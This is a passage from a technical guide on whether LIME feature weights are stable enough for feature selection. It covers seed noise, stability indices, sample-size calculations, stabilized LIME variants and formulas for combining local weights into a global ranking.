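Hall tried to determine whether the classifier or LIME was at fault by explaining the same three predictions with tree SHAP, a version of SHAP that computes contributions from the structure of the trees and needs no surrogate model. At the median prediction, tree SHAP also gave the noise feature a relatively high contribution, higher than that of one of the four real features, so the classifier was probably relying on noise there. At the 90th percentile, where LIME had ranked the noise feature first, tree SHAP gave it only a small contribution,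 which suggests that the error came from LIME. Hall suspected that LIME's straight-line surrogate had picked up a chance correlation in that region.

Tree SHAP works only for trees and models built from them. For other classifiers, a user can take a few hundred real examples, vary only the suspect feature across its range, and watch the output. If the output never changes, LIME's weight is almost certainly wrong. If it changes, the classifier uses the feature for at least some examples, and the user still has to find out whether it should.

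## Checking whether the weights repeat

LIME rarely gives exactly the same weights twice. For feature selection, this matters only if it changes which features are kept. Knab and colleagues trace unstable explanations to several causes, including random sampling, small changes in the input and changes in the classifier, and they point out that a user may not know which one is responsible. Changing one thing at a time separates them:

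| Source of change | What to vary | What to keep fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | Run LIME with five to ten different seeds | Example, settings, classifier |
| LIME's settings | Kernel width, binning or number of perturbed samples, one at a time | Example, classifier |
| The example | Add small random changes to its numerical values | Settings, classifier |
| The classifier | Refit it with another seed or on a resampled training set | Examples, settings |

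Seed noise affects all four comparisons, so users should measure it first. If changing the seed alone replaces two of the top ten features, a difference of two features after refitting the classifier is not evidence that the classifier changed.

### Why fixing the seed does not remove seed noise

LIME estimates its weights from randomly drawn samples, so every weight contains some sampling error. Under the default settings for tables, a weight is roughly the difference between two averages, one over the quarter of the samples in the example's own bin and one over the rest. If the classifier's outputs scatter around the surrogate's with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of a weight from 5,000 samples is about

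$$0.2\times\sqrt{\frac{1}{1250}+\frac{1}{3750}}\approx0.0065.$$

Suppose two features would get weights of 0.050 and 0.045 with unlimited samples. The difference between their estimates has a standard error of about 0.009, so LIME ranks them in the wrong order in about 29% of runs. With 20,000 samples, the standard error halves and the order is wrong in about 14% of runs.

Users can fix the seed with the package's `random_state` setting. LIME then draws the same perturbed samples each time the script runs, and the weights repeat exactly. The sampling error remains but is the same in every run, so if the two features above came out in the wrong order, they will stay that way. A fixed seed helps others reproduce a result, but it doesn't show which features another seed would have selected.

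Drawing more samples does reduce the error, and so does averaging the signed weights over several seeds. Ten runs of 5,000 samples cost the same as one run of 50,000 and are about equally precise. (Averaging absolute weights is different, because noise pushes them up instead of canceling.)

### Measuring agreement between runs

Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two measures for repeated runs on the same prediction. Both go from 0 to 100:

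- The variables stability index (VSI) takes every pair of runs, computes the share of selected features that the two have in common, and averages these shares.
- The coefficients stability index (CSI) puts a 95% confidence interval around each weight in each run. For each feature, it counts the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, then averages over the features.

If LIME returns all the features, as it should for this task, the VSI is 100 by definition, so users should compute it on the top $k$ features only. The CSI can be high even when the weights are noisy, because the intervals get wider as the noise grows. If the standard errors are correct, two intervals for the same weight overlap about 99% of the time, however few samples LIME drew. The two features with weights of 0.050 and 0.045 would get a CSI near 100 even though their order is wrong in 29% of runs. A low CSI is more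 informative, because it means the weights vary more than their estimated errors allow.

Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings. It is 1 if they are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. With 12 features, swapping one pair of neighbors lowers it from 1 to 0.993, whether the swap is between places 11 and 12, where it is harmless, or across the cut-off, where it changes which features are selected.

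Jaccard overlap compares only the selected sets. It divides the number of features in both sets by the number in at least one. Two top-10 sets that share seven features contain 13 different features between them, so they score 7/13, or 0.54.

#### Correcting for chance

Some overlap occurs even if both runs choose at random. Two random sets of $k$ features out of $d$ share $k^2/d$ features on average. The computer scientist Ludmila Kuncheva proposed an index that corrects for this:

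$$\frac{r-k^2/d}{k-k^2/d},$$

where $r$ is the number of shared features. The numerator is the overlap beyond chance, and the denominator is the largest value that the numerator can take. The index is 1 for identical sets and averages 0 for random ones.

| | 10 features selected from 12 | 10 features selected from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared features | 9 | 7 |
| Shared by chance, on average | 8.3 | 1 |
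| Jaccard overlap | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Kuncheva's index | 0.40 | 0.67 |

The Jaccard index is higher when two runs share nine of their top ten features out of 12 than when they share seven of their top ten out of 100. But two sets of ten drawn from 12 features must share at least eight, so sharing nine is barely better than chance, while an overlap of seven would almost never happen by chance with 100 features. With more than two runs, users can average the index over all pairs of runs.

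### A noise floor for one feature's weight

Patel (2026, *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*) measured how much LIME's weights varied between random seeds, then tested whether a change in data preparation moved them more. The data came from UCI Adult, a set of 1994 US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Patel trained a random forest of 200 trees on 12 features and left it unchanged for the main experiment. Patel then used LIME to explain the forest's predictions for 120 people from the test set, with 5,000 perturbed samples, all 12 features returned, binning off and five seeds.

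The noise floor is how far the weight for age typically moved between two seeds when nothing else changed. Patel then replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin before passing it to the forest. The six versions used three, five or ten bins, with either equal widths or roughly equal numbers of people.

| Change | Median movement of LIME's age weight, relative to the noise floor | Median rank correlation between the two rankings |
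|---|---|---|
| 3 bins of equal width | 3.23 | 0.986 |
| 5 bins of equal width | 0.59 | 0.993 |
| 10 bins of equal width | 0.06 | 1.000 |
| 3 bins of equal count | 1.15 | 0.993 |
| 5 bins of equal count | 0.99 | 0.993 |
| 10 bins of equal count | 0.10 | 1.000 |
| New seed only | 1 | 0.944 |

The age weight moved beyond the noise floor in only two of the six versions, both with three bins. When Patel expressed each weight as a share of the total size of all 12, only the one with equal-width bins still did. Without the floor, binning would have seemed to affect the age weight in all six versions, because the weight moved at least a little in each.

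The rankings barely changed. A correlation of 0.993 corresponds to one swapped pair of neighboring features, and 0.986 to two. A new seed changed the ranking more. The 0.944 in the last row would result if one feature moved three places and two other neighboring pairs swapped. Even so, the median overlap between the top-three sets was 1.00 in every row.

For each person, Patel used the same seed before and after binning, so both explanations used the same perturbed samples. The last row of the table compares runs with different seeds. A ratio below 1 therefore means that binning had a smaller effect than changing the seed. It doesn't mean that binning had no effect or made LIME more stable. Using a shared seed makes it possible to detect small effects, and comparing them with the noise floor shows whether they are large enough to matter to somebody who runs LIME once.

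Patel ran the same test with KernelSHAP, the form of SHAP that works with any classifier. The value it gave age changed by 2.4 to 59 times its noise floor across all six versions. KernelSHAP was also about five times less noisy than LIME when values were expressed as shares of the total. But it used 60,000 classifier outputs (1,500 combinations of features, each averaged over 40 background rows), while LIME used 5,000. Twelve times as many samples would reduce LIME's noise by a factor of about 3.5, so the difference in sample size could explain most of the gap in noise.

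### Why a ranking of thousands of features is harder to repeat

Patel's top three features hardly changed, but this may not hold for data with many more features, partly because more useless features could reach the top by chance. Each useless feature gets a small random weight. The largest of these weights is typically about 1.8 standard errors from zero among ten useless features, and about 3.4 among 1,000. With the standard error of 0.0065 from above, those are weights of about 0.012 and 0.022. A useful feature with a weight of 0.02 would usually rank above all ten useless features, but often below at least one of the 1,000.

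The real weights may also be smaller and closer together, because a classifier can rely a little on each of many features. Visani and colleagues trained a gradient boosting classifier with 100 features on loan data from Italian banks. In LIME's explanation, many features had low weights and almost all looked equally important. They attributed this to the kernel, because with many features nearly all perturbed samples are about equally far from the example. They advised reducing the number of features before using LIME, and kept 20 for their own tests. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use LIME to select the features.

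LIME draws 5,000 perturbed samples by default, so with more than 5,000 features it has fewer samples than weights to estimate. Least squares then has no unique solution, and the ridge penalty determines which of the many solutions LIME returns.

### Changes in LIME's settings

If two reasonable settings give different weights, drawing more samples won't make them agree, because LIME converges to a different set of weights under each setting. In Amoukou and Brunel's credit experiment, halving the kernel width reversed the sign of many weights.

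To test whether the kernel width changes the top-$k$ set, a user can draw one large set of perturbed samples, run the classifier on it once, and fit the surrogate at the planned width and at, say, half and twice that width. Every fit uses the same samples, so seed noise largely cancels. Changing the number of bins requires new samples, so that comparison should use several seeds for each setting.

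In *BayLIME*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2020) measured sensitivity to the kernel width more formally. They drew 5,000 random pairs of widths from a plausible range. For each pair, they divided the distance between the two resulting lists of weights by the difference in width, then took the median across pairs. They used enough perturbed samples to keep seed noise small. This works well for comparing explanation methods, but it doesn't show whether a different width would select different features.

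Settings also affect seed noise. Visani and colleagues ran LIME ten times on the same loan applicant, keeping the seven most important features each time. The explanations agreed closely when the kernel width and ridge penalty were well chosen, but differed from run to run when they were badly chosen.

### A slightly different example

Văduva, Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Measuring the Fragility of Trust*, tested whether explanations survive small errors in the data, such as a rounded income. They made 20 copies of each of 100 examples, adding random noise of about 3% to every numerical value, and explained each copy. Their score, which they call CIES, is

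$$\text{CIES}=\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{\text{average change in the weights}}{\text{size of the original weights}}\right).$$

Both quantities are weighted sums in which the top feature counts fully, the second counts half, the third a third, and so on. A score of 0.5 means that the weights changed by half their own size on average. These are the scores for LIME with a random forest and three gradient boosting packages:

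| Dataset | Random forest | XGBoost | LightGBM | CatBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer churn | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| German credit | 0.79 | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Employee attrition | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.65 |

Văduva and colleagues proposed CIES as a new index, and its formula doesn't allow for seed noise, so LIME would score below 1 even if the 20 copies were identical to the original. With the default binning, a 3% change that leaves every value in its original bin doesn't affect the weights, so any difference comes from that noise. Tree SHAP, which draws no random samples, scored between 0.81 and 0.97 on the same classifiers. The gap between its scores and LIME's is consistent with seed noise lowering LIME's scores, but doesn't prove it. A simple control would be to compute the same score for the unaltered example with 20 new seeds.

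Some of the change in the weights may also be correct, since the classifier can rely on different features for the altered example. This probably matters less for feature selection than the other sources of change, because the global ranking averages over many examples.

### A refitted classifier

If two features carry much the same information, one classifier may rely mostly on the first and another, trained with a different seed, mostly on the second. LIME can describe both classifiers correctly and still give two different rankings. Using more perturbed samples or a better kernel width won't fix this. This can be tested by refitting the classifier several times, explaining the same examples each time with enough perturbed samples to keep LIME's sampling noise low, and comparing the top-$k$ sets. Counting how often each feature is selected across the refits shows which ones depend on a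 particular fit.

Patel's experiment included one refit, a second forest trained on binned ages. It performed almost as well as the first, with an area under the ROC curve (the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one) of 0.913 against 0.914. Age's share of the total LIME weight changed by a median of 0.0072, compared with 0.0033 when the forest stayed the same and 0.0044 from a new seed alone. Because the classifier and the data changed together, the experiment can't show how much of the change came from refitting.

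### How many samples are enough

The number of samples needed depends on the gap between the features to be separated. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, give a formula for scores that are averages of random samples, which also works approximately for binned LIME weights:

$$n=\left(\frac{z}{\text{gap}}\right)^2(\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2).$$

Here $z$ is a cut-off from the normal distribution, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of feature $i$'s weight multiplied by the number of samples that produced it. In the example with weights of 0.050 and 0.045, $\sigma_i^2$ is about 0.213 for both features. For an error rate of 10%, the method uses $z=1.645$, which gives about 46,000 samples. Halving the gap between the weights would quadruple this to about 185,000.

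S-LIME, a variant that Zhou, Hooker and Wang published in 2021, does this kind of calculation automatically. It builds the surrogate one feature at a time, adding the feature that correlates most strongly with the surrogate's remaining error. Before each addition, it tests whether the top feature's correlation exceeds the second's by more than sampling error could explain. If not, it estimates how many samples it needs to tell the two apart and draws more.

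Goldwasser and Hooker also offer two tests for an existing ranking. One finds how many of the top places are in the right order. The other checks whether the top-$k$ set is correct, regardless of the order within it, by requiring every feature in the set to score significantly higher than every feature outside it. Feature selection needs only this second test, which a set can pass even if its top two features are too close to separate. The tests assume that the scores are independent and normally distributed. In experiments with SHAP, the error rates stayed within the chosen limits.

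Drawing more samples and repeating an ordinary test until it passes raises the real error rate above the stated one, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Goldwasser and Hooker avoid this either by using a stricter test that remains valid however often it is repeated, or by discarding the old samples after a failed test. Discarding samples suits LIME poorly because all of its weights come from the same samples, so it would have to start again after each failure.

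For LIME, they adapted S-LIME and tested it on neural networks trained on five datasets, allowing up to 100,000 perturbed samples per explanation, 20 times LIME's default. For the top two features, the highest error rate for any example was 8%, within the limits of 10% and 20% that they had set. For the top five, they recorded no errors on three datasets, but the procedure could not reliably determine the order on the other two, one of which was Adult, with only 12 features. The error rates cover only examples for which the procedure reached an answer in at least 90% of runs, so they leave out the hardest cases.

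#### Using prior knowledge instead of more samples

BayLIME, the method that Zhao and colleagues proposed, reduces seed noise by combining the new samples with a prior estimate of the weights, such as the average weights from explanations of similar examples. In the simplest case, with one standardized feature and equal proximity weights of 1, the result is

$$w=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\alpha n}\,w_{\text{prior}}+\frac{\alpha n}{\lambda+\alpha n}\,w_{\text{LIME}},$$

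where $n$ is the number of perturbed samples, $\lambda$ expresses confidence in the prior, and $\alpha$ is higher when the surrogate fits the samples more closely. If $\lambda/\alpha$ is 200, the prior supplies two thirds of the weight at 100 samples but only 4% at 5,000. BayLIME is therefore most useful when the classifier is too slow for many samples.

Zhao and colleagues explained house-price predictions 200 times each and used Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical, to measure how well the rankings agreed. With fewer than about 200 samples, LIME's rankings agreed very little, but agreement rose quickly above that number. BayLIME without prior knowledge did no better than LIME, so BayLIME's improvement over LIME came from the prior knowledge. BayLIME has no rule for choosing the number of samples, so Zhao and colleagues point to a 2020 method by Slack and colleagues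 that uses the width of the uncertainty intervals around the weights.

### Plain LIME against stabilized versions

In *ITL-LIME*, Raza, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several versions on four small health datasets of 523 to 763 people, using a support vector machine and a neural network for each. They explained each of 40 examples per dataset five times and measured the Jaccard overlap of the top three features. The table gives the lowest and highest averages among the eight combinations of dataset and classifier.

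| Method | How it tries to stabilize the weights | Lowest overlap | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | Nothing added | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| S-LIME | Draws samples until its tests pass | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| BayLIME | Adds prior knowledge | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| D-LIME | Uses a cluster of real examples instead of random samples | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ITL-LIME | Uses real examples, including some from a larger related dataset | 1.00 | 1.00 |

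If two sets of three features differ by one feature, their overlap is 0.5. If no two runs differed by more than one feature, an average overlap of 0.79 means that about two in five pairs of runs selected different sets. That is a lot of disagreement for data with 10 to 16 features, and the average is lower than the top-three overlap in Patel's experiment.

ITL-LIME is Raza and colleagues' own method, so its results need independent confirmation. Its perfect score is also less impressive because ITL-LIME, like D-LIME, doesn't draw random perturbed samples, which are the main reason repeat runs differ. The results for S-LIME and BayLIME are better evidence that stabilizing LIME works, since Raza and colleagues had no stake in them and both methods still use random samples. But all of these tests used the top three features of single predictions, so they don't show how stable a top 15 averaged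 over many predictions would be.

### Weights that repeat and are still wrong

Patel points out that a stable explanation can still be wrong. For the neural network on one of the diabetes datasets, D-LIME and ITL-LIME both had an overlap of 1.00, but their surrogates' agreement with the classifier, measured by F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.63 for D-LIME and 0.66 for ITL-LIME. BayLIME can also give stable but wrong explanations, which Zhao and colleagues call "consistently and robustly bad", because a bad prior pulls every run toward the same wrong answer.

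Drawing more samples can make a wrong weight look more trustworthy. In the earlier cancellation example, feature 1 had a LIME weight of zero although the classifier used it. With few samples, a seed might by chance give feature 1 a weight large enough to keep it, but when the sample is large, every seed gives a weight close to zero and LIME drops the feature.

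## Combining local weights into one ranking

LIME produces a separate set of weights for each prediction, but feature selection requires one ranking of all the features. Suppose a user explains $n$ predictions and puts the weights in a table with one row per prediction and one column per feature, so that $W_{ij}$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the explanation of prediction $i$. To rank the features, the user has to reduce each column to a single score. Several formulas do this, and they can produce very different rankings.

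Most users rank features by their mean absolute weight. *φ-Table* (2025) describes the same practice among SHAP users and notes that it usually produces a ranking with no information on direction, uncertainty, fidelity or stability.

### Six formulas and what they assume

Let $a_{ij}$ be the weight $W_{ij}$ without its sign, and $n_j$ the number of predictions in which feature $j$ has a nonzero weight.

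| Score | Formula for feature $j$ | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | $\bigl\lvert\frac{1}{n}\sum_i W_{ij}\bigr\rvert$ | Pushing the output in the same direction most of the time |
| Mean absolute weight | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i a_{ij}$ | Large or frequent effects in either direction |
| LIME's own score | $\sqrt{\sum_i a_{ij}}$ | Large or frequent effects in either direction |
| Average over appearances | $\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_i a_{ij}$ | Large effects where the feature appears, however rarely that is |
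| Homogeneity-weighted score | $h_j\sqrt{\sum_i a_{ij}}$ | Large or frequent effects concentrated in one class |
| NormLIME | $\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_i \frac{a_{ij}^2}{\sum_k a_{ik}}$ | Large effects that dominate the explanations they appear in |

For text, Ribeiro and colleagues proposed scoring each feature by the square root of the sum of its absolute weights. Over a fixed set of $n$ predictions, this score ranks features exactly as the mean absolute weight does, because the sum is $n$ times the mean and taking a square root doesn't change the order. Evidence for or against one ranking therefore applies to the other.

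van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, set out the assumptions behind LIME's score. It treats features with larger weights as more important, and also features that occur more often. They doubt the first assumption when the weights come from different predictions, because the size of a weight also depends on how many features share the explanation and on the probability that the surrogate has to match. The second causes trouble in text, where words such as "the" collect many small weights and end up near the top.

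The average over appearances is meant to remove the advantage of frequent words, but it assumes that a feature has a similar effect wherever it occurs. If a word matters a great deal for one class but also appears in documents about other things, those documents pull its average down.

Their homogeneity-weighted score deals with that case by multiplying LIME's score by a factor $h_j$ between 0 and 1:

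$$p_{cj}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{i\in c}a_{ij}}}{\sum_{c'}\sqrt{\sum_{i\in c'}a_{ij}}},\qquad H_j=-\sum_c p_{cj}\log p_{cj},\qquad h_j=1-\frac{H_j-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}.$$

Here $i\in c$ runs over the predictions that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and $p_{cj}$ is the share of feature $j$'s importance that falls in that class. The entropy $H_j$ is zero if all the importance falls in one class, and highest if it is spread evenly. $H_{\min}$ and $H_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest entropies among the features. The feature with the highest entropy always gets $h_j=0$, and so a score of zero, however large its weights are. That may be reasonable for words in documents on twenty topics, but it makes little sense for a table with two classes, where a column such as blood pressure can be the main reason for predictions of both classes.

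*NormLime* (Ahern, Noack and colleagues, 2020) multiplies each absolute weight by its share of the total absolute weight in the same explanation, then averages the results for each feature over the explanations in which it appears. This only partly answers the doubt about comparing weights across predictions, because doubling all the weights in one explanation leaves their shares unchanged but still doubles their contributions to the scores.

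### One set of weights, several orders

Suppose a user explains ten predictions, five from each of two classes. Feature A has a weight of +0.30 in five of them and −0.30 in the other five. Feature B has +0.20 in all ten. Feature C has 0.90 in one and 0 in the rest.

| Score | A | B | C | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed mean | 0 | 0.20 | 0.09 | B, C, A |
| Mean absolute weight | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.09 | A, B, C |
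| LIME's own score | 1.73 | 1.41 | 0.95 | A, B, C |
| Average over appearances | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.90 | C, A, B |
| Homogeneity-weighted score | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | C, then A and B tied |
| NormLIME | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.58 | C, A, B |

B ranks first by the signed mean, A by the mean absolute weight and C by the average over appearances, so a user who kept only one feature would keep a different one under each of these formulas.

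The formulas measure different things, so arithmetic alone can't show which is right. A has the largest typical effect, so it is the natural choice if every prediction counts equally. C matters for only one prediction in ten, but it probably decides the outcome in those cases. If those cases are a rare disease, C may be the feature to keep.

The ranking can also depend on small differences in the formula. Ahern and colleagues write LIME's score as the square root of the sum of squared weights, whereas the 2016 article sums absolute weights. With squares, the scores are 0.95 for A, 0.63 for B and 0.90 for C, so C moves above B. Comparing published rankings therefore requires knowing which version each one used.

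### Signed weights cancel on tables

With LIME's default binning, the signed mean fails because it is close to zero for almost every numerical column, not just for unusual features like A.

A binned weight compares the example's bin with the other three. Let $m_b$ be the classifier's average output for bin $b$ and $\bar m$ the average of the four. The weight for an example in bin $b$ is then

$$w_b=m_b-\frac{4\bar m-m_b}{3}=\frac43\,(m_b-\bar m).$$

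The differences $m_b-\bar m$ add up to zero, so the four weights do too. Each quartile bin holds a quarter of the training data, so a random sample has about the same number of examples in each bin, and the mean of their signed weights is about zero. For example, if the average outputs $m_b$ are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, the weights are −0.40, −0.13, +0.13 and +0.40, and the mean absolute weight is 0.27.

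The cancellation is exact, apart from sampling noise, if the classifier is additive, meaning its output is a sum of separate functions of each feature. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that a feature's weight then depends only on that feature's function and the example's bin. For other classifiers, the same argument holds if the kernel is very wide, and holds approximately at the default width if the table has many columns.

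After positive and negative weights cancel, the signed mean mostly reflects noise and imbalance in the data. For example, if a yes in a yes-or-no column raises the output by 0.2, the column's weight is +0.2 for examples with a yes and −0.2 for the others. The signed mean is then 0 if half of the examples have a yes and 0.16 if 90% do, even though the column has the same effect on the classifier in both cases.

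The signed mean also depends on which class's probability LIME explains. In a two-class problem, the package explains the probability of class 1 for every example by default. A user can ask for the predicted class instead, which reverses all the signs for examples predicted as class 0. If the classifier predicts class 0 in the two lower bins of the example above and class 1 in the two upper bins, the weights become +0.40, +0.13, +0.13 and +0.40. Their signed mean is 0.27, the same as the mean absolute weight. It now measures how far the feature supports the classifier's decisions, which is a sensible basis for ranking.

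Researchers still use both signed and absolute averages. *An Explainable Failure Prediction Framework for Neural Networks in Radio Access Networks* (2026) includes a setting for whether to sum a feature's contributions over time with or without their signs, before averaging over predictions. In *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026) compute the signed mean and the mean absolute value, select the top features under each, and keep only those on both lists. They use SHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time and records the change in output.

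Serramazza and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 20 informative and 20 uninformative channels. None of their four versions selected an uninformative channel, but they found 19, 9, 4 and 2 of the informative ones. Keeping only features that pass two tests is cautious and can discard many informative features. Applying this rule to the top two features in the ten-prediction example would keep B and drop A. The rule would do worse with default LIME weights on tabular data, because chance would largely decide which features made the signed list.

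### Noise that survives averaging

The mean absolute weight avoids cancellation, but it has a problem with noise. Suppose the classifier ignores a feature, so that its true weight is zero in every prediction and LIME's estimates are normal noise with standard deviation $s$. The positive and negative errors would cancel in a signed mean. Once the user drops the signs, every error counts as positive, and the average settles at

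$$\mathbb{E}\lvert W\rvert=s\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx 0.8\,s.$$

Explaining more predictions does not lower this number. With $s=0.05$, the useless feature scores 0.040 whether the user explains a hundred predictions or a million.

For a feature with a true weight of $\mu$, the corresponding average is

$$s\sqrt{2/\pi}\;e^{-\mu^2/2s^2}+\mu\bigl(1-2\Phi(-\mu/s)\bigr),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\mu=0.03$ and the same noise, the score is 0.047. The classifier uses one of these features and ignores the other, yet their scores differ by only 0.007.

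With enough predictions, the real feature would rank above the useless one if both had the same amount of noise, because the score rises with the true weight. But noise varies between features, and a useless feature with $s=0.06$ scores 0.048, which puts it above the real one. In tabular data, rare categories are noisier than common ones because fewer perturbed samples contain them. With 5,000 samples and the scatter of 0.2 assumed earlier for seed noise, the standard error is 0.0065 for a quartile bin of a numerical column and 0.013 for a yes-or-no column that is yes in 5% of rows. If both columns were useless, the numerical one would score about 0.005 and the yes-or-no one about 0.010.

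At that scatter, $s=0.05$ corresponds to only about 85 perturbed samples. Under the default settings for tabular data, the problem mainly affects features with true weights below about 0.01, though a classifier with a hundred features may have many such features near the cut-off.

The remedy is to average the signed weights for each prediction over several seeds, then take the absolute value of each average. Averaging over ten seeds reduces $s$ from 0.05 to 0.016, so the useless feature now scores 0.013 and the real one 0.030. Averaging the *absolute* weights instead would leave the scores at 0.040 and 0.047.

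If running ten seeds takes too much compute, two can be enough. For each prediction, this method multiplies the feature's weight from one seed by its weight from the other, then averages the products over all predictions. The errors in the two weights are independent, so the average product for a useless feature goes to zero. For the feature with a true weight of 0.03, it goes to $0.03^2=0.0009$, with a standard error of about 0.0001 for 1,000 predictions. The average product estimates the mean squared weight, so rare large effects count for more than they do in the mean absolute weight.

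### Features that LIME leaves out

When LIME returns only the top $K$ features, most code counts the missing weights as zero. With $K=10$, a feature that comes eleventh in every explanation gets a global score of zero and ranks below one that comes tenth half the time and last otherwise.

The average over appearances has the opposite weakness. It ignores the missing weights, so it includes a feature's estimates only when they are large enough to make the list. Suppose the cut-off is an absolute weight of 0.10 and the noise again has a standard deviation of 0.05. A feature with a true weight of 0 makes the list in about 5% of predictions, with an average absolute weight of 0.119 when it does. A feature with a true weight of 0.11 makes the list in 58%, with an average of 0.144.

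| | Useless feature | True weight of 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Average over appearances | 0.119 | 0.144 |
| Mean absolute weight, missing weights as zero | 0.005 | 0.083 |

In this example, the mean absolute weight clearly separates the two features, while the average over appearances gives them nearly equal scores. NormLIME also divides by the number of appearances, so it has the same weakness. Returning all the features solves both problems. For tabular data, it also makes the two averages practically identical, because every column then has a weight in every explanation.

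### Which predictions to explain

A global score describes only the predictions that went into it. In the ten-prediction example, C mattered in one prediction. If half of the sample had been cases where C matters, C's mean absolute weight would be 0.45 and it would rank first. A small random sample can also miss such cases. If they make up 10% of the data, about 35% of random samples of ten contain none.

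Serramazza and colleagues draw the same number of training examples from each class, at most 50 or 100 depending on the type of data. This stops a large class from dominating the ranking. The scores are then computed as if the classes were equally common, which suits balanced accuracy better than overall accuracy. Drawing from the training set also keeps information about the test set out of feature selection.

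Ribeiro and colleagues developed submodular pick to choose a few predictions for people to inspect, rather than to rank features. It uses the global scores to look for a small set of explanations that together cover as many high-scoring features as possible. At each step, it adds the explanation that contributes the highest total score from features not yet covered. This greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best possible coverage. In their experiment, crowd workers who saw explanations chosen this way picked the more trustworthy of two classifiers more often than those who saw randomly chosen ones.

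This selection method suits a person with time to read ten explanations, but it produces a bad sample for computing an average because it avoids explanations that repeat what others have already shown. A feature that matters in half of all predictions might appear in only one of the chosen explanations. A ranking needs a random sample, with separate samples for each class if some classes are rare.

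### Tests of the formulas on text and images

Van der Linden and colleagues compared three of the formulas on two text tasks:

- **Sentiment.** The data were 3,000 sentences from IMDB, Amazon and Yelp reviews, half positive and half negative. The classifier was an LSTM, a neural network that reads words in sequence, with an accuracy of 85%.
- **Newsgroups.** The data were about 20,000 posts from 20 newsgroups. The classifier was a convolutional neural network with an accuracy of about 75%.

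They explained the predictions for each test set and ranked all the words with each formula. They then deleted words from every test document in the order of the global ranking, up to 20 per sentence and 50 per post. Their measure was the average drop in the probability of the originally predicted class:

$$\text{AOPC}=\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\Bigl\langle f(x)-f\bigl(x^{(k)}\bigr)\Bigr\rangle,$$

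where $x^{(k)}$ is a document without its $k$ highest-ranked words, $K$ is now the largest number of words deleted, and the angle brackets stand for an average over documents. A good ranking puts influential words first, so the curve should rise steeply from the start.

LIME's own score did only slightly better than deleting random words. It did no better at the start of the curve, so the words it ranked highest were no more influential than average. The average over appearances and the homogeneity-weighted score both did clearly better. The average over appearances led slightly on sentiment, and the homogeneity-weighted score led by more on newsgroups, where a word can matter for one topic and be irrelevant to the other nineteen.

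Since LIME's score and the mean absolute weight give the same ranking, this is direct evidence against the most common way of ranking words. However, the test may exaggerate the advantage of the alternatives, because Van der Linden and colleagues computed the rankings on the same documents from which they then deleted words. If a word occurs in only one document, its average over appearances is its LIME weight in that document, so deleting by the "global" ranking partly means deleting by the local one. Testing on new documents would give a fairer comparison.

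The result also doesn't carry over to tables. LIME's score did badly because the many small weights of common words add up, while rare words have no weight in most documents. If LIME returns every column of a table, all columns have the same number of weights.

Frequent words cause similar problems for other explanation methods. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2024), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, combined explanations from Anchors, which looks for words that strongly influence a classifier's decision. Their probabilistic model of the noise in those explanations reduced the bias toward frequent words that have little impact.

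Ahern and colleagues also tested rankings by retraining a convolutional network that was about 99% accurate on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. They removed between 10% and 90% of the features, starting with the lowest-ranked, and retrained the network each time. When the features were pixels, NormLIME matched or beat the best other methods as long as at least half of the pixels remained. With 40% or fewer remaining, LIME and SHAP did better. When the features were outputs of the network's second convolutional layer, NormLIME did better than the other methods at every level of removal. With only 10% of those features left, the error rose by 0.45 percentage points for NormLIME and 0.6 for LIME.

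If someone wants to keep 15 of 100 features, the results for small feature sets matter most, and the two tests disagree on those. The LIME ranking in this comparison apparently used the formula with squared weights, so the experiment provides little evidence about the mean absolute weight.

### Rare but strong effects

An average can also hide a feature that strongly affects the predictions for only a few people. Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021) studied this with SHAP values in *Summarize with Caution*. They interviewed ten developers, all of whom used rankings by mean absolute value somewhere in their work. They then ranked the features of two models in four ways: by mean absolute value, by range (the highest value minus the lowest), by typical range (the 95th percentile minus the 5th) and by how often a feature was among a person's top three.

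In a model that predicted income from the Adult census data, capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses. Capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, but was among the top three features for only 20% of people. Weekly working hours had a lower mean absolute value, 0.43, but were among the top three for 34%.

Seven of the developers then looked at all four rankings. Five used the disagreements to find unexpected behavior or decide what to debug. One noticed a group of patients with a diastolic blood pressure below 20, which is nearly impossible and pointed to missing or mistyped values. The developers also became less sure about which features mattered, and worried about the extra time.

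Averaging absolute weights can make a rare feature look much more important in LIME than in SHAP. Suppose that 5% of people have a capital gain, and that having one raises an additive classifier's output by 0.4, whatever the amount. SHAP compares each person with the average, so it gives +0.38 to people with a gain and −0.02 to everyone else, and the mean absolute value is 0.038. In LIME, all three quartile boundaries of this column are zero, and the package merges boundaries that coincide, which leaves one bin for people with a gain and one for everyone else. LIME compares one bin with the other, so it gives +0.4 to people with a gain and −0.4 to everyone else, and the mean absolute weight is 0.4.

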